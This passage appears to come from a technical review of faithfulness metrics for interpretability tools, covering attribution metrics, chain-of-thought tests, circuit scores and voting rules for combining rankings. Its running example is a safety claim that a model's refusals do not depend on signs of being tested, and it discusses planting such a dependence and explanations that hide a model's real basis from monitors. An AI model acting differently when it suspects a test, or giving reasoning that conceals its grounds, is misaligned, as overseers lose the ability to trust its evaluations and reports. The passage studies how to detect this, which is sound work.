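Correspondence metrics, such as infidelity and faithfulness correlation, test whether an attribution's numbers match changes in the model's score. Faithfulness correlation measures how closely the attributions of removed parts track the resulting falls in score. The two metrics can still disagree. Multiplying the attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) by ten leaves its correlation with the effects of single removals at 1 but raises its infidelity from 0 to 3,199.5. This makes no difference to someone who reads the numbers as relative influence, but someone who reads them as the size of each fall in score will be wrong by a factor of ten.

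Dependence metrics test whether disturbing the features an explanation picks out changes the model's score. Comprehensiveness is the simplest. One variant, AOPC, disturbs features in order of rank and averages the resulting falls in the score. Another, PGI, disturbs the top features and measures the size of the change, whether up or down. If disturbing some words raises the refusal score from 0.70 to 0.90, the explanation gets 0.20 on PGI but -0.20 on a metric that measures falls.

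Metrics of retained support and invariance keep the selected features and remove or disturb the others. Sufficiency measures whether the selected features sustain the score when little else remains, and a metric called PGU measures whether the score stays stable when all other features change. Insertion metrics restore features to a blurred image in order of rank and give better results the faster the score recovers.

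It is not always clear whether two metrics test different claims or one is a noisier measurement of the same claim. Pixel flipping and ROAD, whose rankings disagreed in Klein and colleagues' data, differ in that pixel flipping replaces removed pixels with a fixed value and ROAD replaces them with noise. If the claim is that these pixels matter compared with a blank patch, the replacement is part of the claim. If the claim is about what the model would do without the information, both replacements are meant to imitate its absence, and at least one probably does so poorly. Shanklin and colleagues treat the answer in such cases as dependent on the setting.

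### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues test how much a setting can decide, using the example of US credit law, which requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give the "principal reasons" in a notice. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose those reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. They compare the applicant with an approved reference profile and use the Shapley method to divide the difference in score among the applicant's factors. The Shapley method switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's own one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each factor adds. The notice lists the factors with the largest averages.

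An applicant has four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of the available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Each problem's contribution is averaged over all the orders in which the four can be switched on. In half of these orders, history comes before utilisation, so history adds 0 and utilisation adds 4. In the other half, these contributions are reversed, so each averages 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries.

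But correcting either history or utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor would. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the applicant would not know from the notice to check it.

Under the law, notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their real grounds, and to teach applicants where they fell short so that they can improve or correct errors. The educational purpose counts against the Shapley ranking here, but it doesn't establish that factors should instead be ranked by the gain from correcting each one alone. History and utilisation would come first in that ranking, at 4 each, but correcting both still gains only 4 because they share a single effect. Correcting the two factors on the Shapley notice gains 5.5, and correcting utilisation and delinquency gains 7. Shanklin and colleagues add the opposite case, in which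 either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one alone then gains nothing, so both factors would score zero.

The official guidance doesn't settle the matter either. It requires lenders to give accurate reasons, but they don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any single method. The Shapley ranking would follow only if "principal reason" meant the largest share of responsibility for the difference in score, and the rules don't require that reading.

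The setting is a clearer guide to the reference profile, and it favours one close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving them, one of the guidance's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and an applicant learns more from a comparison with someone who barely passed than with someone far above the threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. The purpose of the notice therefore narrows the choice of specification but doesn't settle it, and the lender has to defend the remaining choices openly.

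### From the wording of a claim to a metric

The same exercise works on a safety claim. It starts with the verb, because "depends on", "does not depend on" and "is enough for" require different comparisons.

| Claim | Comparison that tests it | Family | Beside the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals do not depend on signs of a test | Remove or disguise the signs and keep the rest | Invariance | Comprehensiveness of the top-ranked words |
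| Refusals depend on the harmful request | Replace the request with a harmless one | Dependence | Sufficiency |
| The harmful request is enough to cause a refusal | Keep the request and remove the rest | Retained support | Comprehensiveness |
| Removing a word changes the score by the amount the tool reports | Remove words and compare predicted with actual changes | Correspondence | Any metric that uses only the ranking |

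The claim in the running example is the one in the top row, that refusals do not rely on feature X (the signs of a test). A high comprehensiveness score would show that the words the tool ranks highest matter to the refusal. But the claim is about words the tool scores near zero, and comprehensiveness does not test those.

Infidelity looks like a better candidate, and for this claim it is nearly the same as an invariance test. If the tool predicts that the signs have no effect, the squared error is the squared change in score from removing them. But the tester has to measure infidelity only on those signs. Suppose a prompt has 100 words, three of which indicate a test, and the tool gives those three a zero although removing any one of them moves the score by 0.30. If the tool is right about the other 97, the average infidelity over single-word removals from the whole prompt is 0.0027, which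 looks excellent, but over the three words the claim is about, it is 0.09.

Removing one sign at a time can also miss the dependence entirely. Suppose a prompt contains a heading with the word "benchmark" and a note about grading, and either is enough to keep the refusal score at 0.90. If both are removed, the score falls to 0.20. A tool that removes one sign at a time gives each a zero, and a metric that does the same produces the same zeros. The tester therefore also needs to remove the signs together.

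The tester must next decide which changes in the refusal rate to count. Read literally, "do not depend" rules out changes in either direction, so the tester should count absolute changes. But the developer wants to show that the model will refuse as reliably after release, and only a fall in the refusal rate would undermine that. If the model refuses more often without signs of a test, the literal claim is false, but the worry about release goes away. In that case, the developer should rewrite the claim before choosing the metric, and report having done so.

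Aggregation matters as much, because an average fall of 0.005 over a thousand refusals could mean that every score fell slightly or that five refusals turned into full compliance. All eight metrics in Shanklin and colleagues' analysis aggregate by a mean or a correlation, so none is designed to single out the worst cases. Where one failure could be catastrophic, the specification should use the largest fall or the share of refusals that drop below a limit, both of which the functional allows.

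A developer who can list every sign of a test can remove them and watch what the model does, without any attribution tool. The tool is useful for signs that nobody thought to list. Its score on known signs is some evidence that its zeros are also meaningful for unlisted signs, but the developer has to argue for that step separately in the safety case.

### Are the metrics simply unreliable?

Many researchers interpret the disagreement differently. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) treats it as a question of which metrics to trust, and *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems for Health* (2025) calls unverified metrics unsuitable for real-world applications.

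Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested this on decision trees, which are simple enough that anyone can trace how they reach an answer. They trained trees on images of circles, squares and crosses. For each test image, they took the pixels the tree had checked to reach its answer, weighted them by impurity, a standard measure from tree training, and treated the result as a perfect explanation. It did not get a perfect score on any metric. On black backgrounds, two metrics based on correlation averaged 0.79 and 0.78 instead of the expected 1, and region perturbation, the AOPC described above, averaged 0.22. On textured backgrounds, the two correlations fell to 0.30 and 0.49.

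This counts less against the metrics than it seems to, because the "perfect" explanation makes only one of the claims it could make about the tree. It records which pixels the tree consulted, whereas the metrics test how far the output moves when pixels change. A tree can check a pixel and reach nearly the same answer on either branch. Changing that pixel makes little difference even though it is on the path, so both results are correct. Region perturbation measures the average fall in score, which need not be exactly 1 even for an ideal explanation.

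The poor results on textured backgrounds are harder to dismiss, since the explanations were produced the same way as before. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute these results to the unnatural images created by replacing pixels. That would be a fault in the measurement, whichever claim is chosen. But they also trained a new tree for the textured images, so the background wasn't the only thing that changed.

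Research on graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by edges, supports both views. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) fits seven metrics into a template with two settings, one for how the tester may alter the graph and one for how to measure the effect on the output. The paper proves that, for some models and graphs, changing the permitted alterations can move a score across its whole range. Its experiment is weaker evidence. The ranking of three models changed with the type of alteration, but the models that swapped places differed by only two or three points, and the reported spread between training runs was as large as nine points.

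Azzolin and colleagues also found a defect in a popular metric that deletes a random share of an explanation's edges. An explanation of a graph should contain all the relevant edges and no others, but this metric is equally likely to delete a given relevant edge however many irrelevant ones the explanation contains. When they enlarged explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the metric's score rose from 18 to 21, while the score from a replacement that deletes a fixed number of edges fell from 54 to 34. The popular metric can still measure how much the output depends on the explanation's edges as a group, but it cannot test whether every edge matters.

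An explanation with a perfect faithfulness score can still be uninformative. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for one broad class of graph networks, the only strictly faithful explanation of a whole-graph prediction is the entire graph, which reveals nothing about what the model learnt.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from a later paper, *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin et al., 2026), which studies networks that output an explanation along with each prediction. It finds that the explanation can be wholly unrelated to how the network decides, and that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect this. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, but they also arise without an attacker. It is hard to think of an interpretation under which these explanations would be accurate, so a better specification alone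 would not fix a metric that passes them.

Both diagnoses can therefore be right about the same pair of metrics, but the developer has to consider them in order. Until someone has written down the claim, the developer can't tell whether a metric measures it inaccurately or tests something else.

### Beyond attributions and rationales

Shanklin and colleagues limit their analysis to attributions and rationales for single outputs, and to metrics that alter the input of a fixed model. Even for attributions, they leave out tests that remove features and retrain the model. A circuit test alters the model's internal activity, so the functional would have to allow comparisons between the intact model and an altered one. The families carry over in part, because the sufficiency of a circuit resembles retained support and its necessity resembles dependence. But rival concepts of faithfulness are harder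 to exclude for circuits, because a circuit might reproduce every output by a different computation from the full model's, and researchers would have to decide whether to call it faithful.

Testing written reasoning takes a further step, because someone must first decide what the text claims. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave small language models hints and collected the cases where a hint changed the answer. The usual test counts an explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint, and by that test at least 80% were unfaithful in every setting. They then applied two other metrics to the explanations that failed. Under the first, an explanation passes if replacing the reasoning with three dots changes the answer. More than 20% passed in many settings, and 60% passed in one. The second metric involves training the model to forget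 one reasoning step at a time, and an explanation passes if forgetting any step changes the answer. For one model, at least half of the cases that could be tested passed.

These metrics test whether the reasoning names an influence, whether the answer depends on the written text, and whether it depends on something stored in the model's weights. The last two hardly cover the same cases. The forgetting metric applies only where the model gives the same answer without its reasoning, and the three-dots metric would rate most of those cases unfaithful.

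Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since no short text can mention every influence. As evidence, they sampled many explanations per question. With a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it came close to 0.9 for one model, though extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or visual markers. A monitor normally reads only one explanation, and its chance of seeing the hint mentioned could be much lower than 0.9. If every question had the same rate, a 13% chance per explanation would be enough to produce that figure.

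*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts reasoning as faithful only if the steps bear on the answer, the answer depends on them, the text discloses every critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. By that definition, an explanation that leaves out a decisive hint is unfaithful, however much the rest of it affects the answer. This is a disagreement about what faithfulness means, which Shanklin and colleagues did not find among attribution metrics. The practical difference is smaller, because Barez and colleagues also distinguish reasoning that misleads from reasoning that merely omits a shortcut. They call the second kind "lossy, not false" and consider it still useful once someone has validated it.

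A developer can often avoid the dispute by wording the safety case's claim precisely. If the claim is that the model's reasoning would reveal when the model refuses because it suspects a test, the failure that matters is leaving out that suspicion. The hint test is then relevant, with hints that resemble signs of a test, and the three-dots metric is not. If the claim is only that the model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, the three-dots metric is the relevant one instead.

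## Testing the metrics and removing duplicates

A metric can address the right claim but measure it badly. This is hard to check because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes, nobody can directly observe a gold standard for faithfulness. Researchers instead construct cases where they have good reason to think one explanation is more faithful than another, then count how often the metric scores that explanation higher.

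### Random explanations as a floor

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* introduced this test in 2022 and called the result diagnosticity. For a metric *F* and two explanations *u* and *v* of the same output,

D(*F*) = P( *F* scores *u* above *v* | *u* is more faithful than *v* )

In the study, *v* gives every word a random importance score, and *u* comes from a real attribution tool. The assumption is that a tool that uses the model will nearly always beat one that doesn't. If this is false for a share of the pairs smaller than ε, the estimate is off by less than ε.

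The study used 8,000 pairs of explanations for each combination of three text datasets and two models. With the language model BERT, comprehensiveness scored 76.7% on average and sufficiency 73.6%. The worst metric scored 8.1%. It passes an explanation only if removing the top-ranked word changes the model's answer. That rarely happens, so both explanations in a pair usually fail, and the test counts a tie as an error. The metric therefore scored low because it seldom distinguishes the two explanations, not because it rates random ones higher.

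The set-up also inflates some metrics' results. Word omission, one of the tools, scores each word by how far the model's probability falls when that word is removed. One of the metrics measures how closely an explanation's scores track those falls, so word omission gets a perfect result by construction. Word omission supplied about a sixth of the pairs. Without them, the metric's average would fall from 66.9% to about 60%.

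Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, ran a similar test with other tools and some much longer texts. Normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency scored 0.394 and 0.349, both worse than chance. Ties are probably part of the reason, because the normalised comprehensiveness formula counts every rise in the model's score as zero.

Still, random explanations provide a useful minimum test. If a metric can't distinguish a tool's explanations from random ones on the developer's own model and prompts, the developer should drop the metric or find out whether the tool is at fault. Passing this test is weak evidence for a metric, because a safety case needs one that can distinguish a good explanation from a plausible wrong one.

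### Editing the model so that the right answer is known

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, replace the random explanation with a plausible one. For a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?", they alter one copy of a model to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer no. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer and an unfaithful one of the second's. A metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which the metric, applied to one copy, scores that copy's explanation higher than the other's.

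Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning. Four of the metrics alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Filler Tokens is the three-dots metric described above, Early Answering cuts off a third of the reasoning, Adding Mistakes swaps a word for its opposite, and Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation, and works for reasoning written before the answer or a justification written after it. Simulatability tests whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer. Counterfactual Edits inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word.

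The alteration can be a false fact in the prompt or, with a method called MEMIT, a change to the model's weights. These are the results for fact-checking:

| Metric | Qwen, fact in prompt | Qwen, changed weights | Gemma, fact in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 | 0.459 | 0.280 |
| Early Answering | 0.752 | 0.484 | 0.416 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.478 | 0.563 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning | 0.559 | 0.493 | 0.598 |
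| CC-SHAP, justification | 0.554 | 0.541 | 0.540 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 | 0.468 | 0.405 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.077 |
| Counterfactual Edits | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The last two metrics score near zero, again because of ties. Filler Tokens drops from 0.824 to 0.008 when it gives a yes/no label instead of a continuous score. Developers should therefore use the continuous version of a metric when they have the choice.

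Paraphrasing did best across all four tasks and both models when the false fact was in the prompt. It was the only metric above 0.5 in all eight measurements, though it was significantly above 0.5 in only five and never exceeded 0.61.

Zaman and Srivastava report that the two editing methods give strongly correlated results, at 0.91 for fact-checking, 0.90 for analogies and 0.96 for counting. But those correlations include two metrics that score near zero under either method. For the other six metrics, the correlation is −0.37 for fact-checking, 0.89 for analogies and 0.15 for counting. On fact-checking, Filler Tokens ranks first of the six under one method and last under the other. Correlations based on only six values aren't precise, but these don't support a claim that the usable metrics keep their ranking when the editing method changes.

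Many of the "faithful" labels on the analogies may be wrong. If an edit has worked, the altered model should assign a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other copy's. This was true of nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogies. Model size also affects diagnosticity. As Qwen grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, Paraphrasing's diagnosticity rose from 0.741 to 0.936 on counting and fell from 0.711 to 0.396 on analogies. A metric's published diagnosticity is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on another model.

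A developer can use the same method to check the metrics behind the claim that refusals do not rely on signs of a test (feature X), by training a copy of the model to refuse mainly when a prompt contains such signs. For that copy, an explanation that gives the signs a score of zero is false, and a sound metric must rate it poorly. A metric that misses this planted dependence should be left out of the safety case. One that catches it may still miss a dependence that arose naturally, because the model might compute that dependence in another way.

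Metrics can also be tested against human labels, despite Jacovi and Goldberg's objection. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests a metric against annotators' judgements of written reasoning. The benchmark's documentation was inconsistent with its released data on the four label codes, so the codes' meanings had to be settled before testing.

### A known pair in the wrong order

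In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tested their metrics on whole models. They gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B the hint test on hard science questions, with four language models as judges. Qwen's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%, so Jia and colleagues took Qwen to be the more faithful model.

They then applied metrics that need no hint. An entropy metric measures how much uncertainty remains in an outside model's answer when it is given only the reasoning. Two gradient metrics measure what share of the answer's sensitivity is to the prompt (Grad-DE) and what share is to the reasoning (Grad-Nec). Two more metrics use KL divergence to measure how far the model's answer probabilities shift when either the prompt or the reasoning is hidden from it.

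The entropy and gradient metrics put Qwen ahead, but the KL metrics did not. One KL metric, KL-Nec, hides the reasoning, which should cause a larger shift in the more faithful model, but the shift was smaller by a statistically significant margin. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and unreliable on its own.

That conclusion may be too harsh. The judges assessed whether the reasoning disclosed the hint, while KL-Nec tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Jia and colleagues themselves call these properties logically independent, so Qwen could disclose more even if its answers depend less on its reasoning. But Grad-Nec also aims to measure dependence, and it gave the opposite order. Getting the order right is also weak evidence for a metric, because with only one pair of models, a worthless metric has an even chance of doing so.

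The other KL metric, which hides the prompt, is flawed whichever criterion is chosen. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the metric's value depends strongly on the remaining uncertainty, so it partly measures confidence. A developer should check for this before using it on refusals, where models are often close to certain.

### Three scores that agree on the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. To score a circuit, they replaced the signals from the rest of the model, ran the circuit on 100 prompts and measured how close its output probabilities came to the full model's. On another 100 prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model (or, on one task, a correct answer). A score misranks a pair if the circuit it ranks first did worse on the second set of prompts.

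The score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of circuits that four automatic search methods had found in pretrained language models, depending on the method. Two other scores, based on the margin between right and wrong answers, had similar overall error rates.

In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or 8.5%, all three scores favoured the worse circuit. The main score was wrong in about 29% of all comparisons. If the other two were wrong as often and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong in about 2.4%. The higher rate is unsurprising because all three scores came from the same runs with the same replaced signals. A reviewer who required all three scores to agree would have accepted the worse circuit in those 1,354 comparisons.

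Most of those mistakes were small. Only 144 of the 1,354 lowered held-out performance by five percentage points or more, and with 100 test prompts some of the smaller gaps must be noise. In a larger experiment on circuits that Geng and colleagues had deliberately altered, that share was higher, at 2,378 of 5,809. A circuit can also legitimately match the full model's probabilities better but its top answers worse, so some reversals reflect two specifications of faithfulness rather than an error. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that matching answers do not show that the mechanism is the same. But if a safety case cites a circuit because it reproduces the model's answers, agreement among three scores of this type does not establish that it does.

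Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced signals, which make the circuit run under conditions that never occur in the full model. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. In 96 cases the better circuit then scored higher, on new prompts as well. Because they chose the cases and tried up to 50 restorations for each, the result shows that replaced signals can cause a misranking but not how often they do.

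### What the perturbation itself does

The same problem affects every metric that deletes words. Zhao and Aletras point out that a text missing its important words may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model may not process it as it processes the original. A fall in the score may reflect damage to the text rather than the loss of those particular words. Early Answering can have this defect because it may cut the text off mid-sentence.

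Zhao and Aletras suggest a gentler perturbation, which blanks out part of each word's internal representation in proportion to the word's importance score. This raised diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency, but both are still close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

The choice of replacement signals (the baseline) can matter more than the choice of metric. On a task about comparing years, Geng and colleagues' main score misranked 4.4% of pairs of altered circuits when the replacement signals came from another prompt, and 53.4% when they were zeros. Signals from another prompt gave the lowest misranking rate for such pairs in all 14 tasks. However, the held-out test also used signals from another prompt, which favours that choice.

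A control perturbation helps to show whether a score changed because the model depends on the deleted words or because the deletion damaged the text. If deleting the signs of a test lowers the refusal score by 0.12, and deleting the same number of irrelevant words from the same prompts lowers it by 0.10, most of the first drop probably comes from the damage. Rewriting the prompt so that it reads naturally without the signs is better still, but the tester must then check that nothing else important has changed.

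### Finding duplicates

Metrics that pass these tests may still provide less evidence than the same number of independent metrics would. Two metrics are duplicates if their errors have a common source. A majority vote counts each duplicate as a separate vote, and an average gives extra weight to the method they share.

Some duplicates are visible in the formulas. Jia and colleagues' gradient metrics divide the answer's sensitivity between the prompt, the reasoning and the answer itself. The three shares add up to 1, so unless the answer's own share changes, Grad-Nec rises by as much as Grad-DE falls. The agreement between these two metrics about Qwen and DeepSeek was therefore closer to one success than to two. Geng and colleagues' three scores have different formulas but use the same runs. To find such overlaps, the developer can list each metric's comparisons, assessment rule, aggregation,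 data and helper models.

Comparing formulas can also show that similar metrics are not duplicates. Paraphrasing and Filler Tokens both alter the written reasoning, but Paraphrasing gives a higher score when the answer stays the same, and Filler Tokens when it changes. A model that ignores its reasoning entirely would get a perfect score on Paraphrasing and zero on Filler Tokens. This is a serious weakness in the metric that did best on causal diagnosticity.

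Correlation is harder to interpret, because two good metrics should correlate simply because both track the truth. Duplicates also make the same mistakes, which the developer can observe only on cases with known answers. Suppose two metrics are each right on 800 of 1,000 such cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 40 cases, and they will be right on 94% of the cases where they agree. If both are wrong on 150, most of their errors have a common source, and they are right on only 83% of the cases where they agree, hardly better than the 80% that either achieves alone.

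Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to do well on one metric and checked whether the others improved. If two metrics are duplicates, training on one should nearly always improve the other. Among the four metrics that alter written reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 configurations on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. Unrelated metrics would improve in perhaps half, so these four are related but far from interchangeable.

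Sun and colleagues also used the forgetting metric, which belongs to another family. Training on the reasoning metrics improved the forgetting metric in 40 of 48 configurations, a higher rate than the reasoning metrics improved each other. These counts include very small improvements. Belonging to the same family is therefore not enough to show that metrics are duplicates.

### Merging, weighting and selecting

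When metrics share nearly all their errors, the simplest remedy is to reduce them to one. The developer can keep the metric that did best on known cases, or average them and treat the average as one metric. Averaging reduces random noise but does not remove the shared error.

When metrics overlap only partly, the developer can give each family of metrics the same total weight and split it equally within the family. With three removal metrics and one invariance metric, each removal metric gets a sixth of the weight and the invariance metric gets half. Weighting families equally is still a judgement, and a family that is irrelevant to the claim should get no weight.

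A developer with dozens of metrics may prefer to run only some of them. Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025), in *Metritocracy*, use social choice theory to define when a subset represents the full set. Let *C*(*N*, *r*, *a*) be the number of metrics in the full set *N* that place tool *a* among the top *r*, and *C*(*K*, *r*, *a*) the number in the subset *K*. The subset satisfies positional representation for a group size *g* if, for every tool and every *r*,

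*C*(*K*, *r*, *a*) ≥ ⌊ *C*(*N*, *r*, *a*) / *g* ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 metrics and a group size of 10, a tool that comes first on 23 metrics must come first on at least two in the subset.

This condition prevents the subset from under-representing a tool's successes, but not from exaggerating them. A second condition, positional proportionality, prevents both errors by requiring that the share of metrics that place a tool in the top *r* differ by at most ε between the subset and the full set. Any rule that awards points by rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, then gives each tool an average on the subset that is within ε of its average on the full set.

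Procaccia and colleagues prove that a subset of log(2*m*)/ε² metrics is always enough for *m* tools. For ten tools and an ε of 0.1, that is about 300 metrics, so the bound doesn't help someone who has only twelve. But twelve metrics have only 4,096 subsets, so a computer can check them all. On two collections of language-model benchmarks and one of hospital quality measures, the paper's methods found smaller subsets than the ones in use, with tighter guarantees.

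None of this removes duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues warn that if the full set over-represents some type of metric, the subset will too. Suppose nine near-identical removal metrics rank tool A first and three unrelated metrics rank tool B first. With a group size of 3, the subset must include at least three metrics that rank A first and one that ranks B first, so the imbalance remains. If the developer merges the nine into one before choosing the subset, B leads by three metrics to one.

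Procaccia and colleagues also let users name groups of metrics that the subset should represent. But a group of *s* metrics is guaranteed only ⌊*s*/*g*⌋ places, where *g* is the method's group-size parameter, so a group with fewer than *g* metrics may get none. The developer should therefore merge duplicates before selecting a subset, and use the selection only to save time and money.

### The metric that agrees with no other

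Once the developer has merged the duplicates, a metric that correlates with none of the others may be useless, or it may be the only one that measures something different. Its lack of correlation is therefore not enough reason to remove it.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) presents a new metric that tests whether the internal features shared by a model's written reasoning and its answer cause the answer. In a small comparison on one model, it correlated with older metrics at about 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30. The paper says these low values are expected and not a deficiency, because each metric measures something different. That is reasonable, but a metric that was mostly noise would also correlate weakly with the others.

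Rerunning a metric with new random choices is an easy way to check for noise. In the standard theory of measurement error, the correlation between two metrics cannot exceed the square root of the product of their correlations with their own reruns. A metric that correlates with its own rerun at only 0.16 can therefore correlate with any other metric at 0.40 at most, and it needs to be fixed before anyone interprets its disagreements. The developer should also check that the metric distinguishes between the tools, which the two outlier metrics in Saifullah and colleagues' work hardly did.

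A metric can be perfectly repeatable without measuring anything relevant, so it must also be tested on a known case that matches its claim. For the claim about feature X, the invariance test on signs of a test might not correlate with any of the metrics that remove top-ranked words. Removing it as an outlier would discard the only metric that tests the claim. The developer should keep it if it detects the planted dependence in the specially trained copy and detects none in a copy without it, however poorly it agrees with the other metrics.

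## Combining rankings by voting rules

After dropping weak metrics and merging duplicates, a developer may still have three or four sound metrics that rank the tools differently. Adding up their scores is awkward because they have no common unit. Infidelity is a squared error, while comprehensiveness is a fall in the model's score. A voting rule avoids this problem by using only each metric's ranking of the tools. Such rules are easy to run and to explain to a board. However, two reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same rankings, and one of the most natural rules can give contradictory results.

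### Four rules

Pairwise majority compares the tools two at a time. Tool A beats tool B if more metrics rank A above B than B above A. In social choice theory, a tool that beats all the others is called a Condorcet winner, after Nicolas de Condorcet, who advocated pairwise majority in 1785.

The Borda count gives a tool one point for every tool that a metric ranks below it, then adds up the points across all the metrics.

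A tool's mean win rate is the share of its head-to-head comparisons with other tools, across all metrics, that it wins. Several large benchmarks use it. If every metric ranks every tool without ties, the mean win rate equals the Borda count divided by a constant, so the two rules produce the same order. The orders can differ when some results are missing.

For each possible order of the tools, Kemeny's rule counts how many times a metric ranks a pair of tools the other way round, and it selects the order with the lowest count. If pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking with no ties, Kemeny's rule returns the same ranking.

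### A majority that contradicts itself

Suppose three attribution tools get these (invented) scores:

| Tool | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 (1st) | 0.35 (3rd) | 0.05 (2nd) |
| B | 0.45 (2nd) | 0.10 (1st) | 0.09 (3rd) |
| C | 0.30 (3rd) | 0.20 (2nd) | 0.02 (1st) |

Tool A beats tool B on comprehensiveness and infidelity, B beats tool C on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and C beats A on sufficiency and infidelity. Each metric gives a consistent ranking, but the majority puts A above B, B above C and C above A, which is called a majority cycle. The developer has no best tool to choose, because for every tool there is another that two of the three metrics rank higher.

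A team might not notice the cycle if it compares two tools and then runs the winner against the third, because this always produces a winner. The order of the comparisons decides which tool wins. C wins if the team starts with A and B, A wins if it starts with B and C, and B wins if it starts with A and C. The other rules make the problem visible as a tie. Borda gives every tool three points, and under Kemeny's rule, three orders tie at four disagreements each.

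In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found cycles in real data from HELM, a public suite that records the accuracy, speed and other properties of language models. They used its results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 (0.65 against 0.49) and wrote shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was faster than GPT-3.5 and more accurate (0.49 against 0.40). But GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and wrote shorter answers.

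The search found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but it covered every set of three models and every set of three metrics out of six, roughly 30,000 combinations per subject, and one cycle was enough for a subject to count. In a separate test on selected sets of models, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 98.3% of cases with three models and three metrics, compared with 94.4% for rankings drawn at random. Inconsistent rankings become more likely as the number of models grows. With nine models and three metrics, the ranking was consistent in 80% of cases. An even number of metrics makes inconsistency more likely because it allows ties, and with nine models and four metrics the ranking was consistent in 58% of cases.

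### Two winners from one table

Young's comparison of three classifiers on 12 language models contains no cycle, but different voting rules still pick different winners. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the regex detector and the pipeline but seventh under the Sonnet judge. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale ranks second under the detector and the pipeline and first under the judge.

Pairwise majority ranks Qwen first, which beats every other model under two of the three classifiers. The full majority ranking is identical to the pipeline's, so the developer would have got the same result from the pipeline alone. This is because the regex detector and the pipeline disagree on only two of the 66 pairs of models, and Sonnet agrees with the pipeline on both. Kemeny's rule gives the same ranking, which has 17 pairwise disagreements with the classifiers, 15 of them with Sonnet.

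The Borda count picks DeepSeek:

| Candidate | Regex | Pipeline | Sonnet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, among all 12 models | 10 | 10 | 11 | 31 |
| Qwen, among all 12 models | 11 | 11 | 5 | 27 |
| DeepSeek, among 7 models | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Qwen, among 7 models | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |

As mean win rates, the first two totals are 94% and 82%.

Qwen wins the majority vote over DeepSeek only because the regex detector is counted twice, once on its own and once as part of the pipeline. Without the separate regex vote, Qwen and DeepSeek tie at one vote each. Fourteen other pairs also tie, and the ties are inconsistent with a single ranking, since Qwen ties with both GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 even though GPT-OSS beats MiniMax under both remaining classifiers. DeepSeek still wins the Borda count, by 21 points to Qwen's 16.

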